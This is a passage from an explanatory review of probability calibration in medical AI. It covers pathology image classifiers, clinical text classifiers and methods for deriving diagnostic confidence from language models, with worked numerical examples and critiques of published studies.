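The 837 biopsies are too few to support the 99.9% level. At that level, the method drops "benign" only when a biopsy looks less benign to the network than all 471 held-out benign ones. This happens to a truly benign biopsy about once in 472 times, an error rate of 0.2% rather than the 0.1% that the level implies. For cancer, the rate is about 0.3%, which matches the single error among 354 cancers. Both calculations treat biopsies as independent, but the 837 came from 123 men.

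Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee for a group, not for one patient. Olsson and colleagues tested the method on 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that the network had seldom or never seen. The network alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction it made 3, and 143 biopsies went to a pathologist. Those 3 errors were 8% of the 36 biopsies that got a single answer. Two were on Cowper's glands, a normal structure that can resemble cancer, and the set had only six examples of it.

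The guarantee failed on slides from other scanners and laboratories, where error rates exceeded the chosen level. But a statistical test comparing the new predictions with the held-out ones could detect the change from only 49 slides when the scanner was new, and from 10 to 12 when both the laboratory and the scanner had changed.

### What is the right answer when pathologists disagree?

A calibration curve needs an observed outcome for every case, and in pathology this is often one expert's opinion. The labels in the renal biopsy study were probably wrong for some images, and prostate cancer grades vary between pathologists. Olsson and colleagues therefore compared the network's sets of grades with 23 pathologists' readings of the same 87 biopsies. Sets at a 67% confidence level contained 65% of the individual readings, and sets at 80% contained 83%. Sets with more than one grade typically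 held two, so the network's answers varied about as much as the experts' did.

When readers disagree, a model's probability can refer to the majority vote, the share of votes, or a later outcome such as whether the patient develops cancer. A model can be calibrated for only one of these unless they coincide. Suppose five of seven pathologists call each of 100 polyps precancerous. The majority label is "precancerous" for all 100, so a model calibrated for the majority vote should give each a probability of 1. A model calibrated for the vote share should give each 0.71, and its ECE measured against the majority vote would be 0.29.

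A calibrated probability can also describe a model's agreement with other readers, which is different from the probability of cancer. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) predicted the decisions of a fixed AI system from human readings of breast tissue. Logistic regression was almost ideally calibrated, with a slope of 0.973. The Bayesian predictor had a slope of 1.121 but separated the AI system's decisions much better. The paper points out that neither result shows that the AI system is correct.

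In *SCALE* (September 2026), Liu and Hassanpour tested calibration separately on easy and hard images. They used photographs of bowel polyps that seven pathologists had sorted into hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, and sessile serrated adenomas, which can become cancer. They trained a simple classifier on the features from each of eight pretrained networks, seven of them built for pathology, and measured the ECE of the positive-class probability with 15 equal-width bins.

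| Agreement among the seven pathologists | Test images | ECE across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Six or seven agreed | 652 | 0.018 to 0.035 |
| Five agreed | 161 | 0.045 to 0.075 |
| Four against three | 164 | 0.111 to 0.310 |

The ECE over the whole test set was between 0.022 and 0.045, which did not reveal the large errors on the disputed images. Liu and Hassanpour warn that models may be overconfident on the cases that pathologists find hardest.

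Part of the difference is noise. By the earlier formula, a perfectly calibrated model with 164 images spread evenly over 15 bins would have an average ECE of about 0.095, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The lowest of the eight values, 0.111 for GigaPath, is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The other seven are 0.150 or higher, too high to be due to chance alone. The middle group is almost the same size and had much lower values, so the small number of images cannot fully explain the difference.

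Liu and Hassanpour acknowledge that estimates on the disputed images vary more, and say they reduced the problem by averaging over ten training runs and eight models. But every run and model used the same 164 images, so the averaging does not reduce the noise from the choice of images.

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups defined by the readers' votes. Suppose a model gives 100 polyps a 0.90 probability of being serrated, and 90 of them are. The pathologists were nearly unanimous on 80 polyps, 79 of them serrated, and split on the other 20, 11 of them serrated. The model is calibrated over the 100, but it is overconfident by 0.35 on the split group and underconfident by 0.09 on the nearly unanimous group. Any model that cannot predict from an image whether experts will disagree about it will show this pattern. Users cannot separate the two groups either, because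 they do not have seven pathologists' opinions when the model gives its answer.

The audit shows that these models give high probabilities to images that experts dispute. That is a form of grouping loss, and better training might reduce it.

### Training on the pathologists' votes

One way to train a model to reflect disagreement among pathologists is to adapt label smoothing, which ordinarily softens every training target by the same amount. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the amount should depend on the pathologists' votes, so that an image with a 4–3 vote gets a target near 0.5 and a unanimous one stays near 0 or 1. Their method is expensive because several pathologists must label every training image.

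Liu and Hassanpour's method, SCALE, imitates these votes. It takes the ten training images of each type that the classifier labels with the highest confidence and blends their features in six steps, from mostly serrated to mostly hyperplastic. A blend near the middle gets a target near 0.5, as if the pathologists had split. SCALE then retrains the classifier on the original images and the blends. The table shows the averages over the eight models.

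| Method | ECE, all images | ECE, disputed images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.030 | 0.151 |
| SCALE | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| Smoothing by real votes | 0.028 | 0.123 |

AUROC stayed at about 0.90 with every method. On the disputed images, SCALE achieved 83% of the improvement that real votes gave. Over all images, it did no better than ordinary label smoothing. The votes also gave a small benefit in Wei and colleagues' original experiment, which Liu and Hassanpour repeated. Ordinary smoothing cut a network's ECE from 0.091 to 0.034, and the vote-based versions gave values between 0.030 and 0.055.

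The comparison between methods on disputed images is more reliable than the individual values because all the methods were tested on the same images. However, the reported significance (p < 0.001) comes from repeated training runs, so it does not show that the ranking would hold on new polyps. The noise floor is around 0.1, so the best methods may also have little miscalibration left to remove.

The majority vote is an unreliable reference for these images. If 4 in 7 of all pathologists would call a polyp serrated, a new panel of seven would reach the opposite majority about 35% of the time. A model that gave 0.5 to every disputed image would get a low ECE, and 0.5 would be a reasonable estimate of how experts would vote. It would still give the patient no information about whether the polyp will become cancer. On two other tissue datasets, SCALE lowered the average ECE from 0.045 to 0.036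 and from 0.052 to 0.042, but those datasets don't have multiple readers, so nobody can check whether the gain came from the hard images.

### Calibration as an explanation

Some researchers count calibrated confidence as a kind of interpretability. Sambyal and colleagues describe confidence scores as pivotal to explaining a network, because they identify cases that need attention. But the explanation is limited. A doctor can rely less on an answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.60 than on one with 0.95, but can't tell from the score whether the network responded to the shape of the cell nuclei or to a pen mark on the slide. A network that uses the pen mark can be perfectly calibrated as long as marks and cancer occur together as often as they did in the calibration data.

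Saliency maps address the second question. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer, but they do not show how often such answers are right. Some methods compute the maps from the network's gradients, while perturbation methods cover or blur parts of the image and record how far the probability falls.

Perturbation maps depend on the network's probabilities, so miscalibration can distort the maps. Suppose a network gives an image a 0.99 probability of cancer. Covering region A lowers this to 0.95 and covering region B lowers it to 0.90, so B seems 2.25 times as important as A. If the network's logits are three times too large, the corrected probabilities are 0.82, 0.73 and 0.68. The drops are 0.095 for A and 0.147 for B, so B is only about 1.5 times as important.

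The claim that calibration improves saliency maps comes mainly from Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*. They compared the maps before and after recalibrating networks trained on photographs of everyday objects, food and birds. They blurred the most highlighted pixels first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. A faster fall means the map found pixels the network used.

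Two perturbation methods improved clearly. Maps from one of them, Meaningful Perturbation, also became smoother and more stable, and were best when the temperature was close to the one that calibrated the network. The gradient methods changed little. Grad-CAM, the method behind many heatmaps in medical papers, also changed little in early experiments, and Scafarto and colleagues left it out of their main results. This is expected with temperature scaling, because dividing every logit by the same number rescales a map computed from the logits without changing its pattern.

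Sambyal and colleagues repeat the claim in their paper on medical images, but Scafarto and colleagues used no medical images. The test also measures whether a map is faithful to the network, not whether the highlighted tissue is related to the disease.

Perturbation methods run the network on images with missing pieces, which are unlike its training images. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that the network therefore has to be calibrated on those images too. The table gives the largest calibration error of two ImageNet networks when part of the image was blacked out. The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so it is not comparable with ECE.

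| Network | No correction | Ordinary temperature scaling | Separate temperature for each amount of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the Vision Transformer worse. ReCalX fits up to ten temperatures, each for a different fraction of the image covered, and it made the maps less sensitive to tiny changes in the image for every network tested. On tabular data, it also identified more important features. In one dataset, removing the three features it ranked highest raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking.

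Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of one image, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With 95% probability, the average squared difference between the actual and ideal explanations is at most twice the calibration error plus 4.9. But for Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among an image's parts, that difference can never exceed 4 anyway. Their experiments are better evidence, though they too used no medical images.

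### Do doctors decide better when they see the confidence?

In principle, a doctor can combine a calibrated probability with independent evidence. If the model gives a 0.90 probability of cancer, the odds are 9 to 1. If the patient then has a blood test result that is five times as common in patients without cancer as in patients with it, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.64. This calculation gives the wrong answer if the score is uncalibrated. It also fails if the doctor's evidence comes from the same image the model used, because the same feature may mislead both.

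Few people reason this way when they see a percentage on a screen. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan's *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 healthcare professionals assessed breast cancer cases online with AI advice. When the AI showed high confidence scores, participants trusted it substantially more, but they relied on its advice too much and their diagnostic accuracy fell. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the advice.

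A smaller study suggests why a score does not prevent such errors. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) asked five experts to classify blood cells while showing them the model's uncertainty. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses, or 40%. Half of those responses concerned cases where the model's uncertainty was low, so a confidence score could not help. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty increased the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. With 30 responses from five people, the true rate of agreement with wrong predictions could be from about 25% to 58%.

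Other doctors barely responded to the AI's confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's confidence rated their own at 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was not. Without that information, the ratings were 7.54 and 7.47. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by about 12% compared with plain AI advice. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a reader study with a gain of that size that found no further improvement in accuracy. Higher confidence with the same accuracy helps only if the doctors were underconfident to begin with.

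*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores. In the paper's own experiments, however, where people answered questions with an AI partner, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their answer.

Large studies of existing readings can look like stronger evidence than they are. Patel analysed 40,285 chest X-ray decisions by 227 radiologists and found that the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 15.7 times as high when the AI system's confidence was above the median. The study randomised whether radiologists saw AI results, but high confidence also goes with visible disease, which would lead radiologists to recommend treatment anyway. Seeing the AI results without the patient's history multiplied the odds by only 1.12 compared with seeing the history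 alone. The same caution applies to a chest imaging study of language models, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, which found that higher model confidence went with more successful collaboration (odds ratio 3.82).

Heatmaps have mixed results too. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers manipulated some of the AI results. In those cases, heatmaps reduced junior readers' rate of biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0%, but senior readers were still misled about one time in six. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotations on the image changed physicians' confidence by at most about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when told that the same kind of advice came from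 an AI system instead of a person.

These studies varied whether doctors saw a confidence score, or how high it was. To test whether calibration itself improves decisions, researchers would have to show doctors the same cases and answers with either the original or the recalibrated scores.

Calibrated scores may be more useful for deciding which images a doctor reads. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a strategy in which the AI system reads the mammograms where its uncertainty is low and radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the uncertainty thresholds on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. With one uncertainty measure, the AI system would have missed a single cancer that the original screening had found. This strategy requires the score to be reliable only near the threshold, and doctors don't have to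 interpret it.

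## Do the same tools work on classifiers that read clinical text?

Reliability diagrams, calibration scores and recalibration work on text just as they do on images if the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. For example, a model might read a pathology report and decide whether the surgical margin (the edge of the removed tissue) contains tumour. It gives each label a probability, as an image classifier does, and a person can check the answer by reading the report. The formulas in the earlier sections use only a probability and a checkable answer, so they apply unchanged.

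Some models assign several labels to one document, such as all the diagnosis codes for a hospital stay. Each code then has its own yes-or-no probability, and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

### Causes of death

A death certificate lists the conditions that contributed to a death. Official statistics record one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) measured the calibration of a model that picks this cause from 2,066 codes. The model is a version of BERT, a widely used text-reading network, with extra training on disease-related text. The public US data contain codes instead of doctors' own words, so the researchers replaced each code with its official title. One input describes a 55-year-old woman with a heart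 attack due to hypertension due to kidney failure, and the right answer is the heart attack. They trained the model on 400,000 certificates from 2014 to 2017 and tested it on 100,000.

The paper's accuracy of 0.990 comes from the team's 2020 study of the model. The paper's accuracies for each chapter of the disease classification average about 0.97, weighted by how common each chapter is.

The model's top-label ECE was 0.014, with confidence slightly above accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.011 but raised the MCE from 0.31 to 0.42. This can happen because nearly all the predictions are in the top bin, and ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's size, while MCE is the largest gap in any bin, regardless of size. Suppose 95,000 certificates are in the top bin and 100 are in the worst one. Narrowing the top bin's gap by 0.003 lowers the ECE by 0.0029, while widening the worst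 bin's gap from 0.31 to 0.42 raises it by only 0.0001.

Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every bin, but the fit depends almost entirely on the most crowded bin. If the model is overconfident there, the fitted temperature lowers every confidence and widens the gap in any bin where the model was already underconfident. Gaps in sparse bins are also unreliable. In a bin of ten certificates with a confidence of 0.5, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.16, so a gap of 0.31 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

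Popescu and colleagues accept the higher MCE because they would send low-confidence certificates to human coders anyway. This is reasonable if the confidence only decides which certificates skip review, but the low ECE does not reflect the model's problems with rare causes. Accuracy was 0.98 for circulatory diseases, 0.71 for congenital conditions and 0.58 for pregnancy and childbirth. Median confidence for the pregnancy chapter was only about 0.3, so most of those certificates would go to a person. But the model was wrong on all of the few deaths from ear disease, with a confidence of 1.

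The inputs were also tidier than real certificates, which contain abbreviations, misspellings and vague wording. The low ECE therefore shows that the model is well calibrated on standard titles, but it may not be well calibrated on what doctors write.

A bin that holds many predictions can also be badly calibrated. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which estimates the probability that each sentence of a radiology report contains an error. Of 19,513 sentences, 12,377 fell in the lowest bin, with an average probability of 0.0037. At that average, about 46 of them would contain errors, but about 2,070 did, and this bin alone adds 0.10 to the ECE. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT classifiers with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03, although at least 80% of their predictions were also in the lowest and highest bins.

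### Pathology reports

In *Natural language processing systems for pathology parsing in limited data environments* (2020), Odisho, Park and colleagues extracted 17 pieces of information from 3,232 prostate cancer reports at the University of California, San Francisco. For the 12 that have only a few possible values, such as whether the tumour has reached the lymph nodes, classifiers chose among those values, and their probabilities were reliable without correction.

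The other five, such as tumour volume and prostate weight, can take many values. For these, a model scored every word and number in the report and chose the highest-scoring one, but its confidence was unreliable. One likely reason is that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the highest image probability in the ovarian tumour study. The labels also gave the right value but not its position, so if the tumour volume was 2, every "2" in the report counted as a correct answer during training.

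Isotonic regression lowered the ECE below 0.03 for all five. With about 320 reports in the test set, a calibrated model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.93 would have an average ECE of about 0.01 by chance, so any remaining miscalibration was small.

Cancer registries face the same task on a much larger scale. Staff at registries in SEER, a US government programme that tracks cancer, read pathology reports and code each tumour by hand. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, trained networks on 1.86 million reports from five registries to predict the cancer's site, subsite, side of the body and histology (cell type). They aimed for 97% accuracy, about the level of human coders. None of the networks reached it when coding every report, so the researchers used selective classification, in which the model codes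 only the reports it is most confident about and people code the rest.

Peluso and colleagues tried four confidence scores, including the highest probability and the difference between the two highest. For each score, they found the cut-off that gave 97% accuracy on validation reports and applied it to 371,820 newer ones. Accuracy on the reports that passed the cut-off exceeded 97% for every task, but the model could code only 40.3% of reports for subsite and 31.1% for histology. The researchers point out that this still saves a lot of work, since the registries process more than 3 million reports a year.

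Selective classification can work without calibration if the model ranks reports well by confidence, but a registry then needs labelled reports to find the cut-off. With calibrated confidence, the registry could find it without labels by accepting reports from most to least confident until their average confidence falls to 0.97. Suppose a model gives 300 reports a confidence of 0.99, 200 a confidence of 0.95 and 500 a confidence of 0.70. The first 500 reports have an average confidence of 0.974, so the registry would accept those and send nearly all the others to its staff.

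The 97% is an average over the retained reports, which are mostly easy ones. In one subsite test, the retained reports covered only 132 of 312 codes. *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026) describes a related model that SEER registries already use. The model learns during training when to give no answer. At 97% accuracy on histology, it kept only 22% of reports, mostly from common and less ambiguous classes.

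### Predicting outcomes from notes

Classifiers can also use clinical notes to predict future events. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted five outcomes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one US hospital. For each outcome, they trained a medical language model, froze it, then trained 32 small classifiers on its features and averaged their probabilities.

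CURA adds two losses to this second step. One penalises confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers. The other works like label smoothing, but pulls each prediction towards the share of events among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes. With the weight that Wang and colleagues chose, it moves the training target at most 1% of the way from the patient's own outcome to that share.

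The table gives Brier scores for BioGPT, one of the three language models tested. The last column shows the Brier score from predicting the overall rate for every patient, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Outcome | Patients affected | Without the added losses | CURA | Overall rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
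| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for more than a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA improved the Brier score on every task but never beat the constant prediction. It discriminated well for deaths within 7 days, with an AUROC of 0.892, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, so a score above the uncertainty means that the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is larger than the resolution term. For 7-day deaths, the reliability term must be at least 0.006. Its square root is about 0.08, so the typical gap between predicted and true risk is at least about 8 percentage points, for an event that affects fewer than 1 in 100 patients.

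The probable cause is class weighting, which Wang and colleagues used in both training steps. As with melanoma, it multiplies the predicted odds of the rare outcome. A correction with an intercept, such as Platt scaling, might therefore help more than the added losses, but they didn't test one. They compared CURA only with ensembles, dropout and the same classifiers without the losses.

Wang and colleagues also treat the other methods' many near-certain predictions as a sign of overconfidence, but a calibrated model would be nearly certain about most of these patients too. For a patient with a 0.88% risk of death, the paper's uncertainty measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.07.

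In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025), isotonic regression worked well on a model that read clinical notes. The model was overconfident at high scores, but after the correction its calibration slope on new patients was 1.003 (interval 0.886 to 1.135), close to the ideal of 1.

### What differs from images

Labels for clinical text often come from other paperwork, whereas a biopsy result usually comes from a separate examination of the tissue. SEER staff code each tumour, which may have several reports, so a single report may not contain the information behind its label. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* describes the reverse problem, in which a report covers specimens from several organs but has one site label. In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection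 in pathology reports*, Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues included an "undetermined" label, so reports without enough information can still be labelled correctly.

Wrong labels distort the reliability diagram too. If a model is right 99% of the time with a confidence of 0.99, but 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is about 0.94 and it looks overconfident. Recalibrating it on those labels would make it underconfident.

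MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same hospital's records, has 8,930 diagnosis and procedure codes, many of them rare, for about 53,000 notes. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the codes are pooled in one set of bins, overconfidence on one code can cancel out underconfidence on another. Measuring each code separately can still hide miscalibration, because nearly every note is an easy negative. Suppose a model gives a code a probability of 0.70 on 20 notes, half of which have it, and 0.002 on 4,980 others, 10 of which have it. The ECE is only 0.0008, although the model is wrong on half of the notes where it assigns the code.

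Henning and colleagues put notes above and below a probability of 0.5 into separate bins and weight every bin equally. With one bin on each side, the score for this code would be 0.10. This score is noisier because they allow bins with as few as five notes. If a calibrated model gave five notes a probability of 0.70, the gap between that probability and the observed frequency would average about 0.17, and their bin would count as much as one with thousands of notes.

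Doctors often paste earlier notes into new ones, and Odisho and colleagues found reports that repeated the same sentences many times. Like image patches from the same patient, notes that share a pasted paragraph are not independent cases. If copies end up in both the training and calibration sets, the model has already seen some of the calibration text, so the fitted correction will be too weak. Splitting the data by patient avoids most of this problem.

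Peluso and colleagues note that the structure of pathology reports varies between laboratories and registries. One hospital might record tumour invasion only when it is present, while another records its presence or absence whenever someone checks. A report that doesn't mention invasion then means "no" at the first hospital and "unknown" at the second. The prevalence correction can't fix this, because the same text is evidence for different things at the two hospitals.

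Calibration can also depend on which part of a report the model reads. In *Comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for computer-assisted reporting*, Maros, Cho and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on 206 German CT reports of suspected strokes to decide whether the radiologist should have included a standard severity score. The most accurate classifier was right on 89% of reports when it read the radiologist's conclusions, but was poorly calibrated when it read the detailed findings.

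Notes that reveal the outcome can make a useless model look calibrated. Wang and colleagues excluded patients whose discharge summary was timestamped at or after their death in hospital, because such notes mainly describe the death. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die, and the notes of 40 of them mention the death. A model could give those 40 patients a risk of 0.99 and everyone else 0.01, and its reliability diagram would be nearly perfect. In real use, the model reads notes before anyone has died, so it would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 0.01 when the true rate is 0.05.

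Earlier notes can also reveal the likely result of a later test. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) trained text classifiers on patients' previous notes to predict the labels of their chest X-rays, and words related to the disease were among the most important features for every label. Using this information is legitimate if doctors have it when they use the model. But a classifier that relies on an existing diagnosis may understate the risk for patients whose disease is new, so its calibration needs a separate check in patients without that diagnosis.

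## What counts as a language model's confidence?

A generative language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes probabilities only for the next token, whereas a classifier with fixed labels gives each diagnosis a probability. Researchers therefore have to construct a confidence score for the language model's diagnoses before they can draw a reliability diagram, and two methods of doing so can give different diagrams for the same model and patients.

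Suppose a 58-year-old has sudden chest pain and breathlessness eight days after a knee replacement. A model answers that the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. The table shows invented results from five ways of measuring the model's confidence in that answer.

| Construction | Confidence in "pulmonary embolism" | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.80 | Token probabilities |
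| Probability of the written answer | 0.52, or 0.85 after correcting for length | Token probabilities |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.90 | One reply |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.70 | 20 replies |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.65 | The model's activations and labelled answers |

Which methods are possible often depends on access to the model's internal values. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods on open-ended diagnosis. Only 11 work from the model's text alone. The other 16 need internal values such as token probabilities, which Ren and colleagues say limits them to open models.

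### The probability of an answer letter

Suppose the prompt offers four options: A for pneumonia, B for pulmonary embolism, C for a heart attack and D for a panic attack. The model gives the next token a probability of 0.09 for A, 0.72 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.03 for D. The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that are not answers, such as "The". Dividing each of the four probabilities by their total, 0.90, gives B a probability of 0.80. The four rescaled numbers add up to 1, like the output of a four-class image classifier, so the same diagrams and scores apply.

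The confidence of 0.80 in embolism depends on the list of options. Without pneumonia on the list, the same calculation gives 0.72/0.81, or 0.89, although nothing about the patient has changed. The order can matter too, because a model may give higher probabilities to certain letters or positions. If embolism scores 0.88 as option A, 0.80 as B, 0.70 as C and 0.66 as D, averaging the four scores gives 0.76 but takes four times as much computation.

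Rewording a question can change the answer itself. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about patients' records in two wordings. The most accurate model gave matching answers 97.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a small reasoning model. In 0.96% of the most accurate model's responses, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

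By the time a reasoning model writes its answer letter, its own text has usually settled the choice, so the letter's probability can be high even when the answer varies between runs. Suppose that in 100 runs on the same case, the model concludes embolism 70 times and pneumonia 30 times, and the letter that follows always has a probability of 0.99. Each run then looks almost certain, although the model chooses embolism only about 70% of the time.

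Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured confidence on cases that revealed the evidence piece by piece. They scored the full names of ten candidate diagnoses and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. Turning on reasoning raised the ECE in all seven models, but it also made them answer before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases, which may explain much of the increase. Presenting the same findings in a different order changed 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model.

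### The probability of a written answer

Without a list of options, the model has to write out the diagnosis. Suppose it splits "pulmonary embolism" into four tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98. Their product, 0.52, is the probability of writing exactly those words. Each extra token lowers the product, so a detailed diagnosis tends to score below a vague one.

Researchers correct for length in several ways. One is to average the four probabilities, which gives 0.87. Another is to take their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, which gives 0.85. A third is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, or 1.18 here. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity to score how strongly a case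 description supports a diagnosis.

These corrections make answers of different lengths comparable, but the results are no longer probabilities of any event. In the example, the first token largely determines the diagnosis and the others mostly complete the spelling. If the model adds four tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the average rises from 0.87 to 0.93, while the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.52 to 0.50. One method in Ren and colleagues' comparison uses the highest token probability, which here would be 0.99 for finishing "pulmonary". They conclude that specialised medical terms make token-based methods less dependable.

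Different phrasings of one diagnosis also split the probability. The model might write "PE" with probability 0.25, "a blood clot in the lung" with 0.04 and "pulmonary embolus" with 0.01. Adding these to the 0.52 gives 0.82. Someone has to decide which phrasings mean the same thing, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that this is hard for an answer such as "probably" followed by a diagnosis.

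### Confidence stated in the reply

Verbalised confidence needs the least access to the model. The prompt asks for a diagnosis and a percentage, and the model writes, for example, "pulmonary embolism, 90%". The percentage is generated text, like the diagnosis, and models tend to use a narrow range of percentages.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered at the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. Recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence.

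Training can penalise poor confidence estimates directly, for example by subtracting the Brier score from the model's reward. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. They traced the problem to the model learning from its own replies, which makes the training signal for each confidence value proportional to how often the model produces that value. If a model states 0.40 in 1% of its replies, it learns very slowly to state 0.40 on questions where that would be right. Fine-tuning the model first on replies whose confidences cover the whole scale lowered calibration errors on mathematics and general reasoning, but they did not develop this method for clinical questions.

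A related method, which also requires token probabilities, asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.66 and 0.22, the confidence is 0.66/(0.66 + 0.22), or 0.75.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Most models choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question repeatedly can produce different answers. If 14 of 20 replies give embolism, 4 give pneumonia and 2 give heart attack, the majority share is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10 because there are only 20 replies.

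Another score also uses the spread of the minority answers:

score = 1 − H / log₂ k

Here k is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies that chose option i. The entropy is 0 if all replies agree and log₂ k if they are spread evenly. For the 20 replies, H is 1.16 and log₂ 4 is 2, so the score is 1 − 1.16/2 = 0.42. The same replies give a confidence of 0.70 or 0.42, depending on the formula.

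Both scores measure how repeatable an answer is. A model that has learned something false may repeat it 20 times and score 1. Lowering the randomness setting also increases agreement but doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

### A probe on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe, like those trained on image features in the PRISM benchmark, can use them to predict whether an answer is correct. The probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

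Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, paired 500 medical exam questions with one right and one wrong answer each. They trained probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On questions held out from training, the average AUROC was 0.775. It fell by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions as patient messages, clinical notes or casual posts. On questions from a different exam, it fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, not far above chance. Rewriting the second exam's questions in the style of the first did not help, so they suspect the drop comes from how the second exam's wrong options were constructed.

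The probes ranked answers better than agreement among samples did, but asking the two larger models "Is this answer correct?" worked about as well as the probes.

The probes' raw scores were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.135. Much of the remaining error may be noise, because each test used only 100 statements. With that few, even a perfectly calibrated probe with scores spread evenly over the ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.10.

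Half of the training answers were wrong, so the scores are also based on the model being right half the time. If it is right 80% of the time in use, the prevalence formula multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the 0.65 in the first table to 0.88.

### Is the answer right, or does the patient have the disease?

A language model's confidence in an answer, like top-label confidence, is the probability that the answer is correct. Doctors usually need the positive-class probability, which is the probability that the patient has the disease. The two are equal when the model picks the disease on an exam question with only one right option, but they can differ widely in a clinic.

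Suppose 15 of 100 patients with mild breathlessness have a pulmonary embolism. If the question is "Does this patient have an embolism?", the most accurate answer for each patient is "no", with a confidence of 0.85. The probability of disease is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, which may well justify a scan. This subtraction works only for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers an open question with "pneumonia" at a confidence of 0.60, the probability of an embolism is still unknown, and a patient can have both.

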